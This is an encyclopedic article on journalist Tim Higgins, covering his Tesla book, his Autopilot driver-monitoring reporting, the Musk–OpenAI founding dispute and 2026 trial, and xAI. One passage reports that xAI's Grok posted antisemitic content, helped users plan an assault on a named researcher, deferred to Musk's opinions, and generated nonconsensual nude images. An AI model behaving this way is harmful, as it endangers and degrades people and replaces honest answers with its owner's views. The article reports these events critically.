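# Tim Higgins on Elon Musk and the OpenAI lawsuit

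## Higgins's career and his reporting on Tesla

Tim Higgins is an American business journalist who writes a column for The Wall Street Journal. His first book, *Power Play* (2021), is a history of the electric-car maker Tesla under its chief executive, Elon Musk. In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company he helped found as a charity in 2015, along with its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026.

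Higgins knew the car industry before he wrote about Musk, having spent almost a decade reporting on carmakers from Detroit. He studied at the Missouri School of Journalism and earned an MBA at Michigan State University, according to AbeBooks' *Tim Higgins*. The radio station KCRW's guest page, *Tim Higgins*, lists him as a business writer for the Detroit Free Press. He later worked for Bloomberg News as a writer for Businessweek magazine, according to the podcast Case Interview Preparation & Management Consulting, on which he was a guest. He then joined the Journal. After moving to San Francisco he wrote more about Apple and Tesla, but Commonwealth Club's *Tim Higgins* (2021) still described him as an automotive and technology reporter in August 2021, when *Power Play* came out. He has won several awards from the main American association of business journalists and has been a finalist for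 the Livingston Awards five times, according to the podcast Keen On America.

Higgins later began writing his column and co-hosting "Bold Names", the Journal's weekly interview podcast with business leaders. *Power Play* and his best-known story about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, both date from his years as a reporter, so their reliability depends on what people told him and what documents he had.

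Harper Business published his second book, *iWar*, on 16 September 2025. It is about Apple's control of the App Store and the entrepreneurs who attacked it. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book opens in a federal courtroom during the Covid-19 pandemic, where Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, faces a monopoly claim from Tim Sweeney, whose company publishes the video game Fortnite. Penguin lists Musk, as owner of the social network X, among the entrepreneurs, alongside the heads of Spotify and WeChat. Musk therefore appears in both of Higgins's books, though only the first is mainly about a company he runs.

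### Investor to chief executive

*Power Play* starts from the question of whether a startup can break into one of the largest and most entrenched industries in the world. The odds were poor. Higgins points out that the last major new American carmaker to survive was Chrysler, in 1925. Hughey (2023) quotes this passage at length in *'Power Play' doesn't disappoint*. Musk likes to add that only two American car companies, Ford and Tesla, have never gone bankrupt.

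Two engineers, Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, founded Tesla in 2003 and brought Musk in because they needed his cash. They knew he had a reputation for being difficult, since PayPal's board had already removed him as chief executive over his management style. He promised to be a passive investor, but he took over, and people who disagreed with him left, eventually including Eberhard, as Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Power Play'* (2021) summarises the story. Control changed hands several times before Musk made himself chief executive in 2008, according to Publishers Weekly's *Power Play* (2021).

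Most of the book is about how Musk did the job. He set deadlines that his engineers thought impossible and fired people who told him where his reasoning went wrong. Executives went into the weekly meeting wondering which of them he would turn on next. Publishers Weekly mentions a scene where he headbutted a car on a stalled assembly line, and the Kirkus review of *Power Play* calls his style "nano-management". The more serious charge is that Tesla, rushing to meet promises it could not keep, sent cars off the line with doors that would not shut.

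Higgins does not conclude from this that Tesla would have done better without Musk. The Washington Post's reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks, found a paradox at the centre of the book: Tesla could not have succeeded without Musk's money, ideas and pressure on everyone, yet he was also the company's biggest liability. Tesla's need for him is fairly easy to see. The company burned through hundreds of millions of dollars a year and came close to bankruptcy more than once, with late funding arriving each time, and someone had to keep persuading investors and customers that the next car was coming.

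The second half is based on risks Musk created for Tesla as its chief executive that had little to do with building cars. He called someone a "pedo guy" for criticizing his submarine, which was built to rescue boys trapped in a Thai cave. He tweeted that he was going to take Tesla private, which led to an investigation and a fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. He also pushed Tesla into buying SolarCity, a solar-panel company close to failing that he also chaired.

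Higgins is also wary of casting Musk as a hero. Near the end of the book he calls it a "popular myth" that Musk willed Tesla into existence while sleeping on the factory floor, though he grants that Tesla would not exist without him. Musk did sleep at the factory in Fremont, California. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan* describes him going home on 1 July 2018 after camping there for much of a week, on a couch or under a desk, while Tesla tried to build 5,000 of its new Model 3 sedans in seven days. He had originally promised as many as 200,000 by the end of 2017, and six months after that date, 5,000 in one week was an emergency target. Musk was working to end a crisis that his own forecast had helped create, which is much closer to Higgins's view of him than either the myth or its opposite.

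### Testing the Model S

An episode in the chapter "Ultra Hardcore" shows the mechanism in detail. It concerns the Model S, the luxury sedan that Tesla began delivering in June 2012.

A new car needs a long road test because many faults appear only after many miles or in cold weather. Higgins writes that German manufacturers drove their test cars for six million miles and through two winters before they were satisfied. Tesla did not have time for that. Philippe Chain, the executive who handled the problem, got approval for the equivalent of one million miles over six months. That still meant driving roughly 5,500 miles a day across the test cars, and six months was too short to include a second winter.

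Musk insisted that even this shortened programme must not delay the start of production. That condition probably did more damage than the missing five million miles. When testers find a fault before production begins, engineers can change a drawing or a part. Once the line is running, fixing the same fault means late changes to tooling and supplies, which cost more, and if customers already have the cars, it means a recall. Musk's rule made faults no more likely, but it delayed their discovery until they were expensive to fix. Higgins describes Tesla as building an aeroplane while Musk was already taxiing it for take-off.

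Musk also kept changing the car. A few weeks before production was due to start, he ordered larger tyres because he thought they looked better.

Higgins supplies part of a defence of this approach. He writes that Tesla did not want to take chances with safety, but that Musk would let quality problems slide when fixing them meant losing time. Tesla might have run out of money before the second winter, so a thorough German test programme could have put it out of business before it could sell the car. That makes the gamble look reasonable, though less so as a standing habit. It is also not always possible to tell in advance whether a fault will affect quality or safety, which is roughly what Tesla's veteran engineers kept trying to tell Musk.

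### The sources, and "nonsense"

Much of this comes from people Higgins does not name. He interviewed hundreds of past and present Tesla associates, according to the Times of London, whose praise appears on Penguin Random House's page for *Power Play*. The Star Tribune's reviewer thought it unfortunate but understandable that the executives among them were anonymous. The book has 21 pages of source notes but no interview with Musk.

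Higgins offered Musk the manuscript to read and comment on, and he prints Musk's reply in an author's note: "Most, but not all, of what you read in this book is nonsense." The reply is hard to use as a rebuttal because it doesn't identify which parts Musk accepts as true and corrects nothing. Musk later wrote on Twitter that the book was both false and boring.

Higgins wrote that Elon Musk and Tim Cook had talked by phone in 2016 about Apple buying Tesla, that Musk said he wanted to be chief executive of Apple, and that Cook swore at him and hung up. *Elon Musk rejects report that he demanded to replace Tim Cook* (Sharma, 2021) quotes Musk's reply that he and Cook "have never spoken or written to each other ever". Apple also denied the story.

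Higgins attributed the exchange to a former aide who had heard Musk retell it, according to RTTNews' *Musk denies wanting to be Apple CEO, slams iPhone maker for monopolization*. The aide's account can therefore establish only that Musk told the story, and it's quite possible that the aide repeated it accurately but the call never happened. To his credit, Higgins disclosed this sourcing, but readers who saw the anecdote in a headline would not have known about it. The anecdote is a weak part of the book and a poor guide to the reliability of the chapters on engineering and finance, which cover events that many people witnessed and left written records of.

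The best outside check on those is the Los Angeles Times review, by a reporter who had covered Tesla since 2016. Higgins was right on every matter the reviewer knew at first hand, and the review reused Musk's word in Higgins's defense: "If there's any nonsense in Power Play, Higgins isn't the source of it." This is only one reviewer's knowledge and doesn't cover private conversations, but it counts for more than general praise because the reviewer had independent facts to compare with the book.

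The same reviewer thought that Higgins broke little news, and got the impression that Tesla often thrived in spite of Musk, a much harsher view than the Washington Post's paradox. The Post called the book exceptional business journalism but regretted that it never looks closely at the environmental effects of Tesla's cars. Hughey warned that the prose can get lost in technical detail. The Star Tribune's reviewer thought the book left open whether the ends justified Musk's means, and suggested that they might if judged by the benefit to the climate, but might not if judged by the treatment of the people he discarded, though a company history may not need to settle that question.

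NPR's reviewer noticed that the book also contains little about Full Self-Driving, the more ambitious of Tesla's two driver-assistance products. The Journal's news stories are the better source on that side of the company.

### Autopilot and the engineers

Tesla launched Autopilot in October 2015. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with steering that holds the lane, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. From late 2016 Tesla also sold Full Self-Driving, an option meant to extend this to ordinary streets. Both names exaggerated what the products could do at launch. In the autumn of 2016 Musk announced that cars with the company's new sensors, called Hardware 2, would be able to drive themselves entirely once Tesla had improved their software.

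In August 2017 the Journal reported that some of the engineers building Autopilot did not believe Musk's promises about it. Edelstein (2017) summarised the story the next day in *Elon Musk's Lofty Autopilot Promises Rankled Tesla Engineers, According to Report*. Edelstein credits the newspaper but names no reporter, so Higgins's part in the Journal story is unconfirmed. The Autopilot team had lost at least ten engineers and four top managers in recent months, including a director who stayed less than half a year. The Journal linked the friction to disputes over deadlines, design and marketing. Tesla replied that other technology companies were hiring its engineers away in a competitive market.

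Departures alone don't settle that disagreement, since people also leave for money. A letter in the same story is stronger evidence. Evan Nakano, an engineer on the original Autopilot, warned a week before the 2015 launch that the system was not ready. When he resigned, he wrote of "reckless decision making that has potentially put customer lives at risk". His objection is dated and carries the name of someone who worked on the product, whereas most accounts of Musk's companies depend on anonymous sources.

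Later events supported those who doubted Tesla's hardware. Tesla replaced Hardware 2 with the more powerful Hardware 3 in 2019, and in April 2026 Musk said that even Hardware 3 cars could not drive themselves without supervision, although the company had promised their owners that they could.

The story that is certainly by Higgins appeared on 14 May 2018, and *Elon Musk Reportedly Rejected Driver-Monitoring for Tesla Autopilot* (Roy, 2018) credits him by name. It dealt with the narrower problem of how a car that can steer itself for minutes at a time, but may hand back control at any moment, can detect whether the driver is paying attention.

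Tesla used a sensor in the steering column that detects the small forces a hand puts on the wheel. The car warned drivers who let go, but a quick touch dismissed the warning. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, had found that drivers could ignore the warnings and keep their hands off the wheel for up to five minutes, and that a steering sensor cannot detect where a driver is looking.

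Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost* quotes passages from Higgins's story reporting that engineers repeatedly proposed better ways to monitor drivers, both before and after Autopilot's launch. Their ideas included a camera with infrared sensors to track the driver's eyes and sensors in the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands. Executives including Musk rejected the ideas. The unnamed sources cited cost, as well as worries that the technology did not work well or would annoy drivers with constant beeping. One source said, "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it." Others described pressure for each car to reach a set profit margin.

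Tesla told the Journal that it had explored many technologies and had chosen the steering sensor with visual and audible alerts. Members of the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club shared the statement that day in *WSJ Tesla engineers lost argument for more Autopilot sensors* (2018). A spokesperson added that the Autopilot team based its decisions only on safety and customer experience. Musk tweeted, "This is false," and added, "Eyetracking rejected for being ineffective, not for cost." BGR's *Tesla's Autopilot Is Making Headlines Once Again For All The Wrong Reasons* reproduces the tweet, in which he also complained that the Journal had left out that Tesla was the safest car on the road, about four times better than average.

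Musk's denial disputed only the claim that cost was a motive. He confirmed that Tesla had considered eye tracking and decided against it, and that doubts about its effectiveness were one of the executives' reasons, as Higgins had reported. A crash rate for the whole car, even a correct one, does not show whether a driver using Autopilot is watching the road.

A rival system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, was already on sale with a working eye-tracking camera, and Roy priced the parts for the camera and its special steering wheel at about $630. Even if Musk was right that eye tracking was not good enough in 2015, that would not explain why Tesla also rejected sensors that detect a hand on the wheel. Those sensors worked, cost less than ten dollars a car by Roy's estimate, and could not be fooled by the fruit and water bottles that owners were wedging into their steering wheels. Roy concluded that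 only cost could explain leaving them out.

Saving ten dollars is a weak motive on a luxury car, and Higgins's sources had offered another, the fear of irritating customers. A system that keeps interrupting the driver feels less like an autopilot, and that feeling was part of what Tesla was selling. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the reported facts at least as well as thrift does, and it is no more flattering to the company.

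Tesla changed course three years later, in May 2021, when it began using a camera inside new Model 3 and Model Y cars to check whether drivers were paying attention.

American regulators have since reached conclusions close to the engineers'. Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 to add alerts and controls, and in April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that Autopilot's earlier design had not kept drivers engaged. It linked the system to at least 467 crashes, 13 of them fatal, and called Tesla "an industry outlier". In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation, into 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights and steering into the wrong lane. Sina Auto (2026), in *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas*, counts 58 reports and 23 injuries. In November 2026 Hill and Parkinson (2026),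 in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in partly redacted federal filings.

Juries have been less consistent. Two sided with Tesla in 2023, in one case because jurors accepted that the company had always told drivers to stay alert. In August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a pedestrian and awarded $243 million in damages. Tesla has appealed.

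## The dispute over control of OpenAI, 2015 to 2018

In the summer of 2017, while the Autopilot team was losing engineers, Musk was negotiating over who would own and run OpenAI. Most of what the public knows about those talks came out through his lawsuits. OpenAI published its founders' emails in March and December 2024 to answer him, and before the 2026 trial his lawyers obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI blacked out parts of the emails, and Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that industry insiders were using AI tools to try to recover them. Both sides quoted selectively, and in several places the words they left out change the meaning.

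Higgins is not known to have written about these records or to have compared this dispute with Musk's rise at Tesla. His colleagues at The Wall Street Journal covered the records. Ben Cohen wrote a column about Brockman's journal, and Keach Hagey and three other reporters described the feud in a February 2025 feature, which To Vima republished. The Journal's owner, News Corp, licenses content to OpenAI, as the newspaper disclosed in its trial coverage.

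### A nonprofit, with reservations

In early 2015 Musk began having dinner every Wednesday with Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, and they often talked about how the world might end. That May, according to the feature in To Vima, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Both men worried that Google, which was far ahead, would decide what the technology meant for everyone else. Musk told the jury that he got the idea for OpenAI after an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". In testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*, he added that he could have set up OpenAI to make money but chose not to.

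Musk's emails from the time are less definite. On 20 November 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a Delaware nonprofit, and Musk replied within the hour that the structure "doesn't seem optimal". He thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", an ordinary company alongside a charity. OpenAI (2024) opened its timeline of the dispute with this reply, as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. The entry omits his stated reason, which was that paying staff in Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary would muddle their incentives. Musk did suggest a company before OpenAI existed, but his complaint was about pay and independence from Y Combinator, and a month later he put his name and money behind a nonprofit.

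According to The Verge's overview of the trial exhibits, Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission and heavily influenced its early structure. When Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, he told them to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, quote that email and a 2016 exchange in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as the lab got closer to building AI. Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange counts against his later complaint that OpenAI stopped being open, though it has no bearing on whether anyone should profit.

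Musk gave far less than $1 billion. He testified that he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI had earlier put his total at under $45 million, against more than $90 million from other donors. But OpenAI depended on him more in its first years than those totals suggest. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had never expected to supply 70% of the cash. The Verge's *Inside Elon Musk’s messy breakup with OpenAI* (2024) reported that Altman also sought his approval in September 2016 for a deal to buy $60 million of Microsoft's computing for $10 million.

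None of this money came with written terms. GZERO Media's *Musk takes OpenAI to court* pointed out that Musk's first lawsuit relied on a "Founding Agreement" that nobody seems to have written down. On 30 April 2026, under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, Musk acknowledged that no contract governed his donations. He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and a review of the corporate charter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit." The lack of a contract badly weakens any claim that OpenAI broke a bargain with him personally. It has less effect on the claim that OpenAI's managers misused a charity, because their duties to the charity never depended on a deal with one donor.

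### What AGI would cost

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that a competitive lab now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of chips, so a lab with more chips could now run experiments that a lab with fewer could not. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

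In July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year. Donors could cover that. But spending would have to grow exponentially each year, and he thought AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion of hardware. As late as November, Brockman put the most OpenAI could need for 2018 at $150 million and noted that more money would not speed it up. The founders were arguing about billions that OpenAI would not need for years, though its later summaries make the need sound more immediate.

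Musk moved towards a for-profit that same summer. On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk had said a nonprofit was right for the early days but might be wrong now. This is Brockman's summary of Musk's remarks, but he wrote it the same day to someone close to Musk. A week later Musk himself wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course," when forwarding an article about China's AI plans. Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit from 2018, and Musk said he had a tentative plan. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

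### Musk's terms

The talks that followed lasted about six weeks. Musk's lawyers later told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". They took the phrase from notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed. In the notes, Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would also be a "B-corp or C-corp". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Musk said he would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form".

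OpenAI is right that the lawyers' version hides the point of the conversation. But OpenAI's own commentary overcorrects by crediting Sutskever rather than Musk with the idea of tying the new company to the mission. In the notes, Musk talks about philanthropy and keeping the "moral high ground" before Sutskever says anything.

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The registration is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk would accept only a charity. It does not show who was to control the company, the question over which the founders fell out.

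The best evidence on ownership is a message Zilis sent to Brockman on 4 September, in which she called Musk "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent. Musk set out his terms for the board in an email on 13 September. He would have the right to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders, and he wrote, "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." OpenAI's timeline ends the quotation before the "but". Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

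That was a real concession, but Musk's rules limited it. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could stop the board from growing, and Musk could appoint four. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect.

Altman also described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. By Altman's account, Musk replied that he had not given it much thought, "but maybe I should pass it to my children." Altman was a defendant recalling the exchange almost nine years later, and he offered this as the gist of Musk's answer. OpenAI had mentioned the exchange in January 2026 but did not publish any note from the time. Even if Altman remembered it perfectly, an offhand reply to an unexpected question is weak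 evidence of a plan. It does suggest that Musk had asked for control of a technology he considered dangerous before deciding who would control it after him.

Sutskever raised the same worry on 20 September in an email to Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He argued that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become dictator if he chose. Sutskever also pointed out that Musk had asked to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated the job.

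OpenAI tends to quote only this half of the email. Sutskever also told Altman that he and Brockman had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment either, and could not see why Altman cared so much about the chief executive's title. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. According to the Journal's feature, Altman won over Brockman, who then brought in Sutskever, but the email suggests that Altman had won them over only in part.

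Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote back at once, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

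### Brockman's journal

Brockman had kept a journal on his laptop since 2010 to work through decisions. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that nobody knew about it until January 2026, when Musk's lawyers revealed that they had hundreds of pages. The most damaging pages date from November 2017, around the time of a meeting with Musk.

On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt".

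The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* wrongly reported that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission "a lie". His sentence was conditional and concerned a promise he was still deciding whether to make. OpenAI says Musk had asked him and Sutskever in October to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a non-solicitation agreement. It says they never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert the nonprofit.

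That accounts for the "lie" passage fairly well, but not for another line, in which Brockman predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of hiding that they still wanted the for-profit. The word "correctly" is hard for OpenAI to explain. But Musk's lawyers cut the end of that sentence, "just without him". The full sentence implies that Musk had been part of the for-profit and that his co-founders now wanted it for themselves.

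OpenAI maintains that Musk knew about the preference. Brockman's private journal can't settle that, because he used it to record his thoughts and fears, not everything he told people. His email to Musk on 31 January 2018 is more useful. He wrote that to keep the moral high ground, OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". Twelve weeks earlier he had wanted the b-corp. He also mentioned a "very large appetite for investments" and a fundraising structure that Altman was working on, so Musk had some warning. But the email, which OpenAI itself published, may help Musk as much as anything in the journal.

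At trial Brockman said he had written the journal for himself and that having it read in public was "very painful". "But there's nothing in there that I'm ashamed of," he added.

### Tesla and the departure

By then Musk had cut off most of his donations. Savitt asked whether he had known that this would put OpenAI under financial pressure just as it needed more computing power. According to Robertson's courtroom report for The Verge, Musk answered several times that he had been losing faith in OpenAI's direction. He told his own lawyer that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had still been able to cover its critical expenses.

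According to OpenAI, Musk proposed as an alternative that the lab become part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the lab's staff did not want to work there. In one email he called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he considered even that chance small.

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In its timeline heading, OpenAI adds "unless we merged into Tesla", a condition that does not appear in this email. Musk named two options, a major expansion of OpenAI funded by donations and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and said they might do both. He also rejected raising money through an initial coin offering, a sale of new cryptocurrency. OpenAI says that two weeks earlier he had agreed to such an offering, along with a for-profit subsidiary, but it prints no message in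 which he did.

Musk held a farewell meeting with the staff on 20 February 2018 and resigned as co-chair. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) notes that he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI. OpenAI says he encouraged the team to pursue the billions it needed while he built advanced AI at Tesla. In court he said he had started losing confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks, which is compatible with the other accounts.

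The conflict with Tesla, at least, was real. In early 2017 Musk asked OpenAI to send people to help fix Autopilot, and one of them, Andrej Karpathy, later went to work for Tesla. OpenAI says Musk recruited him. Musk testified that he hired Karpathy only after Karpathy said he was leaving, according to The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn’t kneecapping OpenAI*.

### Charity or control

Musk says he paid for a charity and its managers took it. The University of Sydney's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* quotes his lawyers telling jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity, full stop". He testified that his $38 million was "essentially free funding" and that the others had turned it into a for-profit business worth $800 billion. His complaint closely follows his email of September 2017, so he did not invent it after OpenAI became valuable. On this account, the failed talks hardly matter. He had considered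 a company that would support the nonprofit, and when the talks broke down he told the others to remain a nonprofit or start something of their own. He told the court that they could not keep the moral high ground of a charity while maximising profit.

OpenAI says that all the founders, including Musk, agreed in 2017 that donations would not be enough. By its account, Musk demanded a majority stake, control and the top job, and his co-founders refused. He then tried to move the lab into Tesla, left predicting that it would fail, and sued after founding a competitor, xAI, in 2023. "We are here because Mr Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI," Savitt told the jury. Altman attributed the lawsuit to jealousy, but he also called Musk a "critical contributor". In a 2023 text quoted by Fortune (2026), he had told Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you."

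OpenAI's case is much stronger than Musk's on whether he objected to a for-profit on principle. His own emails and the company he registered are enough to show that he did not, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) found that three days of questioning had cast some doubt on his simple story of betrayal. OpenAI is less convincing when it treats his agreement in 2017 as consent to what it did later. He had agreed to a company that he would control at the start, and once that was no longer an option, he asked for a nonprofit.

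Musk's later messages help OpenAI's case somewhat. In December 2018 he put its chance of mattering beside Google at 0% and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He did not say what legal form could raise that much, but it is hard to imagine donors giving it. In March 2019 OpenAI sent him an advance copy of its announcement of a for-profit arm, which would sit under the nonprofit and have capped profits. According to OpenAI, his only comment was "Please be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit ..."

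## Musk's xAI and its rivalry with OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023 with 11 AI researchers, several of whom had worked at Google DeepMind, according to Quartz. He announced the company on 12 July. Between those dates he signed an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

Higgins wrote about xAI while covering Musk's other companies, in a February 2024 column about Tesla and a November 2025 piece about data centers in space. Other journalists wrote the accounts of xAI's chatbot Grok, the bid for OpenAI and the merger with SpaceX.

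### Curiosity as a safety plan

In a live audio discussion on Twitter in July 2023, Musk explained why he thought his AI would be safer than other people's. Milmo (2023) reported in *Musk startup aims to develop 'pro-humanity, maximally curious' AI* that xAI would make its AI "maximally curious" rather than program moral guidelines into it, and that Musk expected an AI that was trying to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity". In April, when he was calling the project "TruthGPT", Musk had said such an AI would be unlikely to wipe people out because people are an interesting part of the universe.

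This argument has an obvious gap, because an AI could be curious about humans without caring what happens to them. Scientists have harmed a great many animals in order to learn about them, and an AI that found humans fascinating could still want only a few of them. Musk's suspicion of hand-written morals is more reasonable, since developers may pick the wrong ones, or train a model to say false things because they are polite. But a company that trains a model to seek the truth still has to use its own judgment to decide which answers count as true.

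In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". It also helped users plan an assault on Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minneapolis. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* quotes Grok's estimate that Stancil was "likely asleep between 1am and 9am". xAI apologized and blamed an update that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, in the same week. Albergotti (2025), in *X lost its CEO, but it hasn’t lost Musk*, called it the world's most advanced model on a series of benchmarks. Users soon noticed that when they asked it about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before replying. The programmer Simon Willison, who had tested this, told the Associated Press that it was "extraordinary", a remark he reposted on his blog (Willison (2025), in *Musk’s latest Grok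 chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions*). xAI's explanation was that the model, having no opinion of its own, had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. So nobody need have programmed the habit, but it is an odd one for a truth-seeking machine.

Six months later users of X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it did so for thousands of pictures. Olson (2026), in *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far*, called Grok the most disturbing of the mainstream AI tools. It isn't clear that xAI ever trained Grok to be curious in Musk's sense, so these failures are weak evidence against the idea. They are much better evidence of how carefully xAI checked its products before release.

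### Tesla's mission and the bid for OpenAI

Higgins had meanwhile noticed what xAI might mean for Tesla. In *Tesla Was Once About AI, Climate Change. Now What?*, Higgins (2024) asked what Tesla's mission was now that Musk's personal priorities were changing. He began with the company's original appeal to investors as an answer to climate change. Musk once said that reducing the risk of catastrophe was why Tesla "exists".

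The question was timely because Musk had written in January 2024 that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI unless he held about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products outside the company. He already owned a separate AI company, xAI. As with OpenAI in 2017, his willingness to develop AI within an organization depended on how much of it he controlled. Two years after the column, Tesla disclosed that it was investing $2 billion in xAI, so its shareholders were paying for a small stake in work that Musk might have done at Tesla.

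On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the OpenAI nonprofit. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI backed the bid, along with the investment firms Valor Equity Partners and Baron Capital and the Hollywood agent Ari Emanuel, and that xAI might have merged with OpenAI afterwards. Altman replied on X, "No thank you," and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion (The Week, *Musk vs. Altman*). OpenAI's board formally rejected Musk's offer on 14 February.

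The price looked low because OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, according to *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman’s plans to convert OpenAI* (Toonkel and Jin, 2025). That valuation is not quite comparable with an offer for the nonprofit's share, though, because it covered the whole company, on which Microsoft, other investors and the staff all had claims.

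The bid could hurt OpenAI even if nobody expected it to succeed. OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and it would have to compensate the nonprofit for giving up that control. It had to negotiate the amount with Microsoft and the other stakeholders, under scrutiny from state regulators. Once an outside group had offered $97.4 billion in writing, OpenAI would have trouble defending a much smaller sum.

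Musk said he wanted to make OpenAI open and focused on safety again, and his lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion. That promise is the best evidence that he was trying to protect the charity, though the possible merger with xAI is the best evidence that this was not his aim, or not his only one. He was accusing Altman of turning a charity's assets into a private AI business, yet his own plan might have put those assets inside xAI. His lawyers evidently did not want the jury to spend long on the bid, but Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that they let in potentially damaging evidence about it by failing to object to a document during Musk's cross-examination in April 2026.

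### Data centers in orbit

In November 2025 Higgins reported in the Journal that Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had each discussed putting AI data centers in orbit or on the moon. He traced the idea to a shortage of energy on Earth. A satellite in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, so its solar panels can supply steady power, and its owner faces fewer regulations.

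Musk's version was the largest. He told a conference held by Baron Capital, one of the backers of the OpenAI bid, that Starlink satellites could supply 100 gigawatts a year. "We have a plan mapped out to do it," he said, according to Gizmodo. He presumably meant that SpaceX would launch that much new capacity every year, since a gigawatt is already a rate. A hundred gigawatts is about a fifth of the electricity the United States uses. He also described a lunar base that would build satellites and launch them into space with a "mass driver", adding 100 terawatts a year, or nearly thirty times the world's current electricity use.

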